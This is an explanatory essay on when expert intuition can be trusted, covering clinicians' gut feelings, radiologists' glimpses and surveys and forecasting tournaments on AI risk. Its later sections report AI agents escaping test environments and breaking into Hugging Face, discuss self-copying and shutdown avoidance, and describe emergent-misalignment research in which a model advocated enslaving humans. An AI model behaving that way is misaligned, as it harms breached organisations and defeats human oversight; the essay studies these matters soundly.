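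Researchers in Klein's tradition usually find experts by asking colleagues who is good. These nominations separate good fire commanders from mediocre ones, but they don't show how often the good ones are right. Larrick and Feiler point out that an astrologer can reason consistently and eloquently without predicting anything accurately. Firefighters at least have a safeguard against this, because their colleagues can see how far the fire spread.

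### Clinicians, formulas and political forecasters

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how accurately human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success, reoffending and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had.

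William Grove and colleagues made the same comparison on a larger scale in 2000, with 136 studies, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in eight, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 65.

Clinicians are less accurate than statistical formulas partly because they are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He worked out a formula that imitated each clinician's judgments, then tested both the formula and the clinician on new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It contained no knowledge that the clinician lacked, but it always gave the same answer for the same test scores. A person's intuition evidently mixes knowledge with a good deal of random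 variation.

Kahneman and Klein do not think these results show that clinicians are inept. Most of the studies involved tasks with only weak cues, which a formula can detect and apply consistently. In none of the studies were clinicians found to have missed a strong cue that the formula had detected. Building a formula requires a suitable list of variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and conditions that stay much the same. Without these, nobody can build a formula to replace the hunch, though that doesn't make the hunch more accurate.

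Experts can also do worse when someone else tells them what to look at. Larrick and Feiler describe a 2004 study in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from written lists of the features in each photograph, or from both. The lists were accurate, but only some of the features were relevant. Trainees did better if they read the list before seeing the photograph, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse, probably because they already had a good routine for picking out what mattered.

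Philip Tetlock studied experts who made long-term forecasts of strategic and economic events. After 15 years, he found that these highly educated specialists were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task rather than the experts. As an example, they say the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how.

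They admit that Tetlock's result was not obvious when he began. It can be hard to tell whether a subject is predictable until someone has spent years checking forecasts against outcomes. Their conclusion is also about long-range forecasts, and some people do predict political events well over a few months.

### When an intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition develops only under two conditions. The person must work in a high-validity environment, where observable cues have a stable relationship with later events or with the results of possible actions. The person must also have an adequate chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. Kahneman and Klein recommend judging whether an intuition is trustworthy by examining the environment and the person's history of learning in it.

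They think medicine and firefighting are fairly high-validity environments. They put the validity of long-term political forecasts and predictions of a single share's price close to zero. In the case of shares, this is because any public information that could predict the price should already have changed it. A high-validity environment can still involve plenty of luck. Good poker players lose many hands, but they can learn which bets pay off over time.

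Practice alone does not make intuition accurate. A trader may spend 20 years watching share prices without learning to predict them, and among thousands of traders a few will have excellent records by chance. Larrick and Feiler add that even in a learnable task, people stop improving if their work never challenges them. Someone who has spent 10,000 hours playing tennis only against beginners will not have become a master.

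Confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each one would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who say they are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

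People tend to feel confident when the information they have fits together, even if it is weak and repetitive. They may also answer an easier question than the one they were asked. For example, when people are told that a university student could read fluently at four, most guess that she has very high grades. They judge how impressive her early reading was and turn that into a grade, although early reading is only weakly related to university results. Such a guess comes to mind as easily as a skilled judgment, and people can't tell the two apart by how they feel.

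The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if people get prompt and accurate feedback, so that experience improves their intuition, and wicked if the feedback misleads them. His example of a wicked environment is a doctor in the early twentieth century who often correctly predicted which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease.

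This doctor would have had an excellent record, and anyone who counted only his correct predictions would have trusted him completely. A good record therefore means little until you know how the outcomes came about. A milder form of this problem is common. For example, a manager who hires only the applicants who feel right will never find out how the others would have done.

### Experts outside their own task

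In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed which occupations produce real expertise. Livestock judges, test pilots, astronomers and accountants performed well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. Nurses, physicians and auditors were good at some parts of their jobs and bad at others.

Kahneman and Klein think professionals are usually skilled at some of their tasks and not others, which they call fractionated expertise. An auditor may be skilled at checking what customers owe a company but much less skilled at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may know whether a firm will sell its products but not whether its shares are underpriced. Both professionals and the people who consult them find it hard to tell where the skill ends.

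Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, tested the same doctors on two tasks. The study included 444 patients in Basel with abnormal vital signs and a suspected infection. After a brief first look at each patient, before any blood tests or scans, a senior doctor rated how likely a bacterial infection was. The doctors' ratings, after adjustment for age and sex, would rank a patient with a bacterial infection above one without it about 87% of the time, compared with 76% for the best blood test.

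The doctors also said whether each patient had more than a 50% chance of dying within 30 days. They said yes for 82 patients, of whom only 16 died, and failed to predict 12 other deaths. One likely reason for the difference is feedback, since emergency doctors soon see test results but probably don't often hear what happened to a patient a month later. Death within 30 days may also be harder to predict, and treatment may have saved some of the patients the doctors expected to die.

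Klein is still impressed by how often experts notice that a case is unlike any they know, and Kahneman by how often professionals stay confident when they move to tasks where they have no skill. Both could be right about the same person. An expert who senses that something is odd is comparing the case with a familiar pattern, which is a skill that practice can build. Predicting the outcome is a different task, which the expert may never have had a chance to learn.

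### A doctor's feeling that a child is seriously ill

*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, by Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, is a rare direct test of an unexplained sense that something is wrong. In this Belgian study of children in primary care, that feeling had a likelihood ratio of 25.5 for serious infection when the child otherwise seemed not to be seriously ill.

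The odds of a serious infection for a child in this group were about 1 to 560. If the doctor had a gut feeling about the child, they become:

1/560 × 25.5 ≈ 1/22

That is a chance of about 4%, or 22 false alarms for every sick child that the doctors' feelings picked out.

The ratio is uncertain because it depends on only six children with serious infections, two whose clinicians had a gut feeling and four whose clinicians did not. The 95% confidence interval is 7.9 to 82. At the low end, a gut feeling would raise the chance of serious infection to about 1.4%, and at the high end to about 13%.

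The same feeling would imply a higher chance of serious illness where illness is more common. In a group where one child in 20 is seriously ill, the odds start at 1 to 19, and a ratio of 25.5 raises them to 25.5 to 19, a probability of about 57%. The doctor's intuition is no better there, but a larger share of the children who prompt it are ill. In the Belgian group, the absence of a gut feeling hardly changes the chance of illness, lowering it from 0.18% to 0.12%.

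Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend that a doctor with such a feeling examine the child fully, ask a more experienced colleague, and tell the parents carefully what to watch for. They warn that sending every such child to hospital could cause many unnecessary emergency visits. But of nine children in the whole study who had serious infections and were not sent to hospital at the first visit, four had given the doctor a gut feeling.

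The feelings could be partly explained. Doctors had them more often about children who were drowsy, didn't laugh or breathed abnormally. One of the strongest triggers was a parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones, and a doctor who is uneasy for that reason is not giving an independent second opinion.

Other studies of sick children have been less encouraging. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a 2019 study of children with fever, found that a gut feeling had limited value, especially when it came from trainees. A doctor's sense that the child was fine was more useful. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling* followed 8,394 children in England with coughs and other respiratory infections. Gut feelings led doctors to prescribe more antibiotics and refer more children to hospital. After adjustment for other factors, though, the feelings were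 not associated with whether a child came back sicker.

The feelings in the English study could still have had a basis. The doctors had them more often when a child was pale, wheezing or short of breath, and these signs may have carried all the useful information. If so, the feeling adds nothing for someone who already knows about the signs, but someone who knows only that the doctor is worried still learns something from it.

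### Cancer and nurses' worry

Family doctors often have a similar feeling about patients who turn out to have cancer. Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of GPs’ gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, combined four studies and found that the odds of cancer were about four times as high when the doctor had recorded a gut feeling as when they hadn't. The four studies differed widely. This odds ratio compares patients who worried the doctor with patients who didn't, so it is not the multiplier for a patient's odds before the gut feeling is taken into account.

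The counts from one of the four, a Danish study, allow a closer comparison with the children. Eight of the 30 patients with cancer had worried their doctor, compared with 248 of the 4,488 without it. That is 27% against 5.5%, a likelihood ratio of about 4.8. In Spain, *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* found that doctors felt alarmed in 22% of consultations and had been alarmed about 59% of the patients who received a cancer diagnosis within two months. Few of the patients had cancer, so the likelihood ratio must be near 2.7. A doctor who is alarmed this often will catch more cancers, but each alarm is weaker evidence of cancer.

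Specialists sometimes rejected referrals that rested on a gut feeling, so some family doctors left the feeling out of their referral letters. Denmark has set up a referral route for patients with vague symptoms, where a doctor's gut feeling is an accepted reason to investigate.

Nurses spend more time with hospital patients than doctors do. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses on four hospital units to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4, at the start of a shift and whenever it changed. A patient's baseline risk of needing intensive care was 0.15% a day. After the highest worry score it was 5.8%, a likelihood ratio of about 40.

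Some of the false alarms were justified. Reviewers who didn't know the scores looked at 492 occasions when nurses thought a patient might be getting worse, and agreed in 77% of cases. Many of those patients recovered without going to intensive care. But nurses told a doctor or other clinician about nearly every patient with a high score, which may have contributed to the transfer that counted as confirmation. The study also couldn't separate intuition from conscious reasoning about the patient's vital signs.

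The table compares four of these judgments. A judgment with a high likelihood ratio can still produce many false alarms.

| Judgment | Likelihood ratio | Chance before | Chance after | False alarms for each correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian doctors: child has a serious infection | 25.5 | 0.18% | 4.3% | 22 |
| Nurses' highest worry score: intensive care within a day | 40.4 | 0.15% | 5.8% | 16 |
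| Danish doctors: patient has cancer | 4.8 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 31 |
| Basel doctors: patient will die within 30 days | 3.45 | 6.5% | 19.5% | 4 |

The evidence is mixed on whether experience makes these feelings more accurate. Reviewers confirmed 79% of the alarms from nurses with more than a year's experience and 68% of those from newer nurses. In a Dutch study of suspected cancer, 43% of patients referred on a gut feeling by doctors with more than 15 years' experience had cancer, compared with 26% for less experienced doctors. In the Belgian study, experienced doctors had fewer gut feelings, and theirs were no more accurate. But that study included only 21 children with serious infections, too few to rule out a difference in accuracy.

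The strongest evidence that hospitals should use nurses' worry comes from a randomised trial published in Nature Medicine in 2025. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested software that infers how worried nurses are from their record-keeping. Nurses who are concerned about a patient watch more closely and write more down, but their colleagues may not notice the pattern. The software showed it to the whole team as a green, yellow or red icon.

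The trial covered 74 hospital units and about 61,000 admissions. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in units with the software and 0.95% in units without it. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter, perhaps because staff noticed problems sooner. The trial tested the whole system, including the display, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' intuition.

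*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026) compared models that predicted cardiac arrest or death 12 hours ahead. The models were scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for catching more events and raising fewer false alarms. A model based on clinical data such as vital signs scored 0.16, one based on signs of nurses' concern scored 0.19, and one that used both scored 0.25. The nurses' records evidently contained information that the clinical data lacked, though even the best score was low.

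A hospital can also act directly on an unexplained worry. Britain introduced Martha's Rule after staff did not act on a family's concerns about a 13-year-old girl, who died of sepsis. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients* explains that the rule lets anyone worried about a patient, including a relative, start an urgent review. The person doesn't have to give a diagnosis and doesn't choose the treatment.

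### A half-second look at a mammogram

Radiologists sometimes report that a breast X-ray looks bad before they have found anything wrong with it. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) tested this in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* by showing radiologists each image for half a second. The radiologists rated how abnormal the image seemed, then marked where they thought the abnormality was.

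Their ratings were better than chance. They scored about 1 on d′, a measure on which 0 means no ability to tell two groups apart. Under the usual statistical assumptions, someone with that score would pick the abnormal image from a pair about 76% of the time. They still scored about 0.6, equivalent to about 66%, when they saw only a woman's healthy breast and the cancer was in the other one. But they could not locate the abnormality better than chance, even when they were more confident that there was one.

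This is an unusually clear case of people detecting that something is wrong without knowing what. Evans and colleagues also ruled out differences between the left and right breasts as the explanation, because radiologists succeeded when they saw only one breast. The researchers found no sign that radiologists were simply responding to dense tissue. The useful information seemed to be in the fine texture of the image.

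The ability depends on training. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, people with no experience of mammograms did no better than chance, however long they looked. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, included earlier mammograms of women who later developed cancer. Colleagues had passed these images as normal, but radiologists did better than chance at telling them from normal images.

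A single glimpse is still unreliable. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images on two occasions. Only 13 met the usual minimum standard for consistency. Agreement between radiologists was poor, at 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Goldberg found the same inconsistency in clinicians. Averaging the impressions of several radiologists should reduce it, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes.

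Radiologists also could not diagnose cancer from a glimpse alone. About 3 in 1,000 women who attend screening have cancer. If a radiologist with a d′ of 1 flagged 10% of healthy women after a glimpse, they would also flag about 39% of those with cancer. Among 1,000 women, they would correctly flag about one and wrongly flag about 100. A radiologist might still reasonably use the first impression to decide which images to study longest.

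### Questions to ask about any hunch

The following questions apply to your own hunches as well as other people's. None of them asks how sure the person feels.

1. Can the person observe anything that reliably goes with the outcome? If nobody has ever predicted such outcomes better than chance, probably not.
2. How many similar cases has the person followed to the end? Years in a job count for little if the results never came back.
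3. Could the person's own actions have produced the results that seemed to prove them right, or hidden the ones that would have proved them wrong?
4. Does the person have a good record on this task, or only on a related one?
5. Is the person sensing something odd in a case in front of them, or predicting how it will turn out much later?
6. How often does the person have the same feeling when nothing is wrong? A list of successes can't answer this.
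7. How common is the problem among cases like this one?
8. Do you already know the facts behind the hunch? If so, it adds little or nothing to them.
9. Would the person feel the same way on another day, and do others who have judged the case separately feel it too?
10. How much would it cost to check, and how much would it cost to ignore the hunch if it is right?

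## Surveys and forecasting tests of AI experts

Nobody gets feedback about AI catastrophe the way doctors and nurses get it about their patients. But researchers have asked several groups of experts what they expect from AI, and enough time has passed to check some of the shorter-range predictions.

### What each group believes

The most frequently quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in autumn 2023. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, who ran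 the survey, report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

As of January 2026, AI Impacts had published no newer survey, and the more recent surveys of AI researchers asked different questions. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticised asking for extinction probabilities and instead asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" According to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a summary by the same team, most respondents did not name an existential threat. This is compatible with the 2023 result, since someone can put the chance of catastrophe at one in 20 and still worry most about harms already happening. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving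 systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. That shows unease, but a person could favour a slowdown with almost any estimate of the risk.

The newest probabilities come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has surveyed regularly since June 2025. For the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

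Most of these experts do not build AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) describes an earlier round in which the 277 experts included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

AI safety researchers are much more worried. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in existential risk and AI safety estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not just AI. The respondents also came from the guest list of a meeting about such risks, so most had already concluded that the danger was serious.

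Superforecasters, generalists who have placed near the top in contests to predict world events, have been the least worried. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute ran, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

| Group | When asked | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
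| Published AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| Mixed expert panel, slow AI progress | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
| Mixed expert panel, rapid AI progress | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 10% |
| Leaders in existential risk and AI safety | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

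An unpersuaded reader who puts the risk at 5% is less of a dissenter than they may feel. That was the median answer among AI researchers in 2023, and it was 13 times the probability of extinction that superforecasters gave in 2022. The reader disagrees mainly with people who work on the danger full time. Selection has shaped that group's opinions, and it can shape an audience's too. *Views on AI Existential Risk* describes a Harvard event where people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began.

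The uneasy researcher may not disagree much with other experts either. In early 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed more than a hundred alignment researchers, and most did not think the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI. The leaders who gave their estimates in February 2026 were also divided over how well alignment was going, and over whether having AI systems do the alignment research was a real strategy or just a hope. Many in the field therefore share the doubt that the main methods will be enough, even if a researcher may be the only one on a team who holds it. A doubt about a particular method could still be a minority view.

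### How much the wording matters

A survey's definition of catastrophe can make agreement or disagreement look larger. According to MIT Sloan, experts who assessed 24 risks from AI judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes on current trends. In that study, a catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses or comparable harm, which is far short of the end of humanity. With a similarly low threshold, the ranking of superforecasters and experts can even reverse. In the 2026 panel, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%, and the public 35%.

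Wording also affects answers about timing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the chance that enthusiasts are more likely to take part. In the 2023 survey, researchers thought there was an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A separate group, asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, gave 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate for either question and produced one when asked.

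The same is probably true of the 5%. Someone who has never worked out a probability of extinction may choose 5% because it sounds small but not dismissive. The surveys show that most AI researchers don't think catastrophe is the likely result of their work, but that few rule it out. They are much weaker evidence that the right number is 5% rather than 1% or 15%.

### Whether the sceptics know the arguments

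*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigated whether experts who are unworried about AI catastrophe have considered the case for it and rejected it, or have never come across it. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies. Of those who gave their occupation, about two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers had attended the same AI safety fellowship as Field.

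The answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we could always turn them off and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. The opposing view, AI as an uncontrollable agent, is that advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control. Many people hold some beliefs from each cluster.

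Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This is a weaker consensus than it sounds, because 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. They may have meant that the danger deserves some attention but gets too much.

Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. The term refers to Bostrom's idea that agents with very different purposes would pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Another term, "scalable oversight", means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew that term fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared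 with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Someone who has never heard why a machine might resist being switched off will assume that the switch will work. But familiarity and worry would also be correlated if worry came first, because people who find the idea of an uncontrollable machine plausible are more likely to read about it and learn the terms than those who find it silly.

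Mixing different groups in one sample can also create a correlation. On a scale from 1 to 5, the safety researchers' average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Suppose the safety researchers also scored two points higher than everyone else in familiarity with instrumental convergence, on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of about 1.2 across the whole sample. That difference alone would produce a correlation of about −0.20 between familiarity and thinking the risks are overstated, even if familiarity made no difference within any group. Field found a correlation of −0.23.

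Field's survey included an experiment that could have helped separate these explanations. Each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, the warnings should have made people more worried than the article did. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. The test was weak because only 87 people reached it and the passages took less than five minutes to read.

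The result is weak evidence about people who have gone through the arguments and still don't accept the conclusion. An outside observer should give their doubt more weight than the doubt of someone who hasn't examined the arguments. The safety researchers in the survey, for their part, knew somewhat less than the other respondents about the more technical parts of machine learning.

### Eight weeks of argument

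In the 2022 tournament, teams of superforecasters and experts exchanged written reasons for about four months, but the gap between the two groups' forecasts hardly changed. Some participants probably spent only a small share of their time on AI, because the tournament also covered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers.

A follow-up in April and May 2023 focused on AI. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) reports the results in *Risk Analysis*, following a longer report in 2024. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned group were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. For eight weeks the two groups read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The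 researchers call this an adversarial collaboration because the two sides worked together to find out why they disagreed.

The median sceptic began with a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended with 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. The groups remained far apart even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's case well.

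These estimates are so far apart that it isn't clear how to split the difference. The ordinary average of the two starting medians is about 12.5%. The geometric mean of their odds, which treats a tenfold change as equally large wherever it occurs, gives a probability of about 1.8%. Somebody who accepts the equal weight view still has to choose between these figures, and the choice matters more than anything the participants learned from each other in eight weeks.

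The groups were much closer on some related questions. Both thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI, including large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, at 30% over the next thousand years, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

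These dates rested on different assumptions about how the world works. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute explains that the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fate of other large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were of little use for prediction. The institute asks how far such beliefs depend on explicit argument, on "difficult-to-articulate worldviews" or on motives unrelated to the evidence.

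A reader who is unmoved by the case for catastrophe is in a similar position to some of the most carefully selected forecasters in the world, who heard the case at length, understood it and stayed unconvinced, partly because they distrust that kind of argument. One commenter on the summary thought this was an extremely strong sign that the case is not good enough. It is some evidence, since the sceptics had good records and had spent a great deal of time on the question. But the concerned group also heard the best case against their view and mostly did not change their minds, so if failing to persuade capable opponents counts against an argument, it counts against the sceptics' argument too.

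Another commenter pointed out that the concerned group had to rely on long arguments because they were predicting a break with history, while the sceptics could observe that nothing like it had happened before. That may explain why the two groups argued differently, but a prediction isn't more likely to be true because it is hard to argue for.

Some participants' beliefs also depended on what their peers believed. For both groups, learning whether their own peers would change their minds was among the most informative things. That is reasonable if the peers are well informed, but it means 11 opinions on one side should count as fewer than 11 independent ones.

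### The question that was meant to help most

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their beliefs about catastrophe. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves without human help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if the answer was yes, because a demonstration would persuade them more than a theory. If the answer was no, the concerned group would worry less, because AI would have progressed for years without developing the predicted abilities.

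Even so, the researchers expected the answer to close only about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap, or roughly 5% of it. They expected near-term economic effects and most measures of AI progress to close even less. The two groups also mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned participants cared about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and whether AI systems would seek power.

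The question remains open in late 2026, but recent events give some support to answering yes. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that over the preceding months, agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' systems. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents left their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its work on new frontier models.

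To survive without human help, AI agents that escape a test environment and break into another company's computers would still have to copy themselves, pay for computing power and keep people from shutting them down. In September 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described agents earning money and buying their own computing power as a possibility, not as something that had happened. The details of the question matter too. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong observed that one criterion would be far harder to meet than the rest for a frontier model that needs specialised hardware, and would take a team of human engineers.

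Anyone who shared the sceptics' view in 2023 should be somewhat more worried after these intrusions, unless they had already expected them. The intrusions also give some support to the uneasy researcher, because measures meant to keep the agents inside their test environments failed. But the sceptics doubted several other steps in the argument for catastrophe, including whether a powerful AI could kill everyone, and a break-in at Hugging Face provides little evidence about those steps.

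### Whether the accurate forecasters are the worried ones

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, scored answers to the 2022 tournament's many short-deadline questions. Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The researchers found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on these questions and how worried they were about the long-range risks, so the scores give an onlooker little reason to trust the more worried participants over the less worried, or the reverse.

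The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In 2022 the superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the experts by almost 4 to 1, based on this question alone. Misses on several such questions would not be independent evidence, because a person who underestimated AI progress in general would tend to get them all wrong.

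A more worried group made good forecasts over a shorter period. Participants in one survey predicted how AI would perform by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later scored their predictions. Three quarters of the participants thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Their median forecasts on five tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. This shows that worried people can forecast AI well, but not that they do it better than others. Predicting a test score a year ahead is also very different from predicting AI's long-term effect on humanity.

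Newer forecasts of capabilities may prove too low as well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists predicted in April and May 2026 how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. The best result when the survey began was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to the panel's year-end forecasts.

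In the summer of 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. AI did so in the autumn of 2026. Forecasters in the lower quarter might reasonably trust their intuitions about the pace of AI less than they did before.

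Superforecasters seem to have learned from such surprises. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters who answered both times raised their estimate of AI's importance by 2040, on a ten-point scale, about twice as much as the experts did. Their median forecast for AGI is now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. These results don't show whether they also changed their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

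In 2022 and 2023, the superforecasters gave catastrophe a very low probability and predicted AI progress that soon proved too slow. To the extent that their risk estimate depended on their progress forecast, it should have risen. Their low numbers therefore offer limited support to a reader who still doubts the risk. But AI's improvement at mathematics doesn't weaken a doubt about a different step, such as whether capable machines would turn on people at all.

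### Researchers' hunches about experiments

Tests of whether AI researchers can predict experimental results are more relevant to the uneasy researcher's doubt, which is about research rather than the end of the world. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) took pairs of ideas from published papers and tested predictions of which idea would score better on a set of standard tests. On pairs from language processing, human experts chose correctly 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. A language model trained on the results of earlier papers and able to look up related work was right 64.4% of the time.

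The model predicted the results, so the descriptions must have contained useful cues. This suggests that the experts failed because they had never learned to use them. Training seems to have made the difference, because frontier models without this training did no better than chance, even with the same ability to look up papers. The model was trained on thousands of comparisons with the answers attached, whereas researchers usually see the results of their own few projects and read about other people's successes.

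The test was hard for human intuition. Both ideas in each pair had been good enough to publish, so the pairs excluded the hopeless ideas that an expert might spot at once. The experts were also judging short descriptions of other people's work. A researcher who has watched a method fail in odd ways for months may know things about it that no description includes. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that years in the field give someone a feel for what will work. That doubt applies equally to the uneasy researcher and to the colleagues who are confident in the method.

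Researchers can also fail to predict harmful behavior in AI models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice and saying that AIs should enslave humans. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts surveyed before the result was published had failed to anticipate it.

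Such polls probably understate how well experts forecast, because researchers are most likely to run one when a result has surprised them. A fair test would poll experts on a random sample of upcoming experiments. But the episode shows that the whole field can share a blind spot about how today's models behave. So if colleagues can't see what could go wrong with a method, that is only modest evidence against the uneasy researcher's doubt.

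### Which questions about AI can train intuition

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, reliable cues and plenty of feedback, give different answers for different questions about AI.

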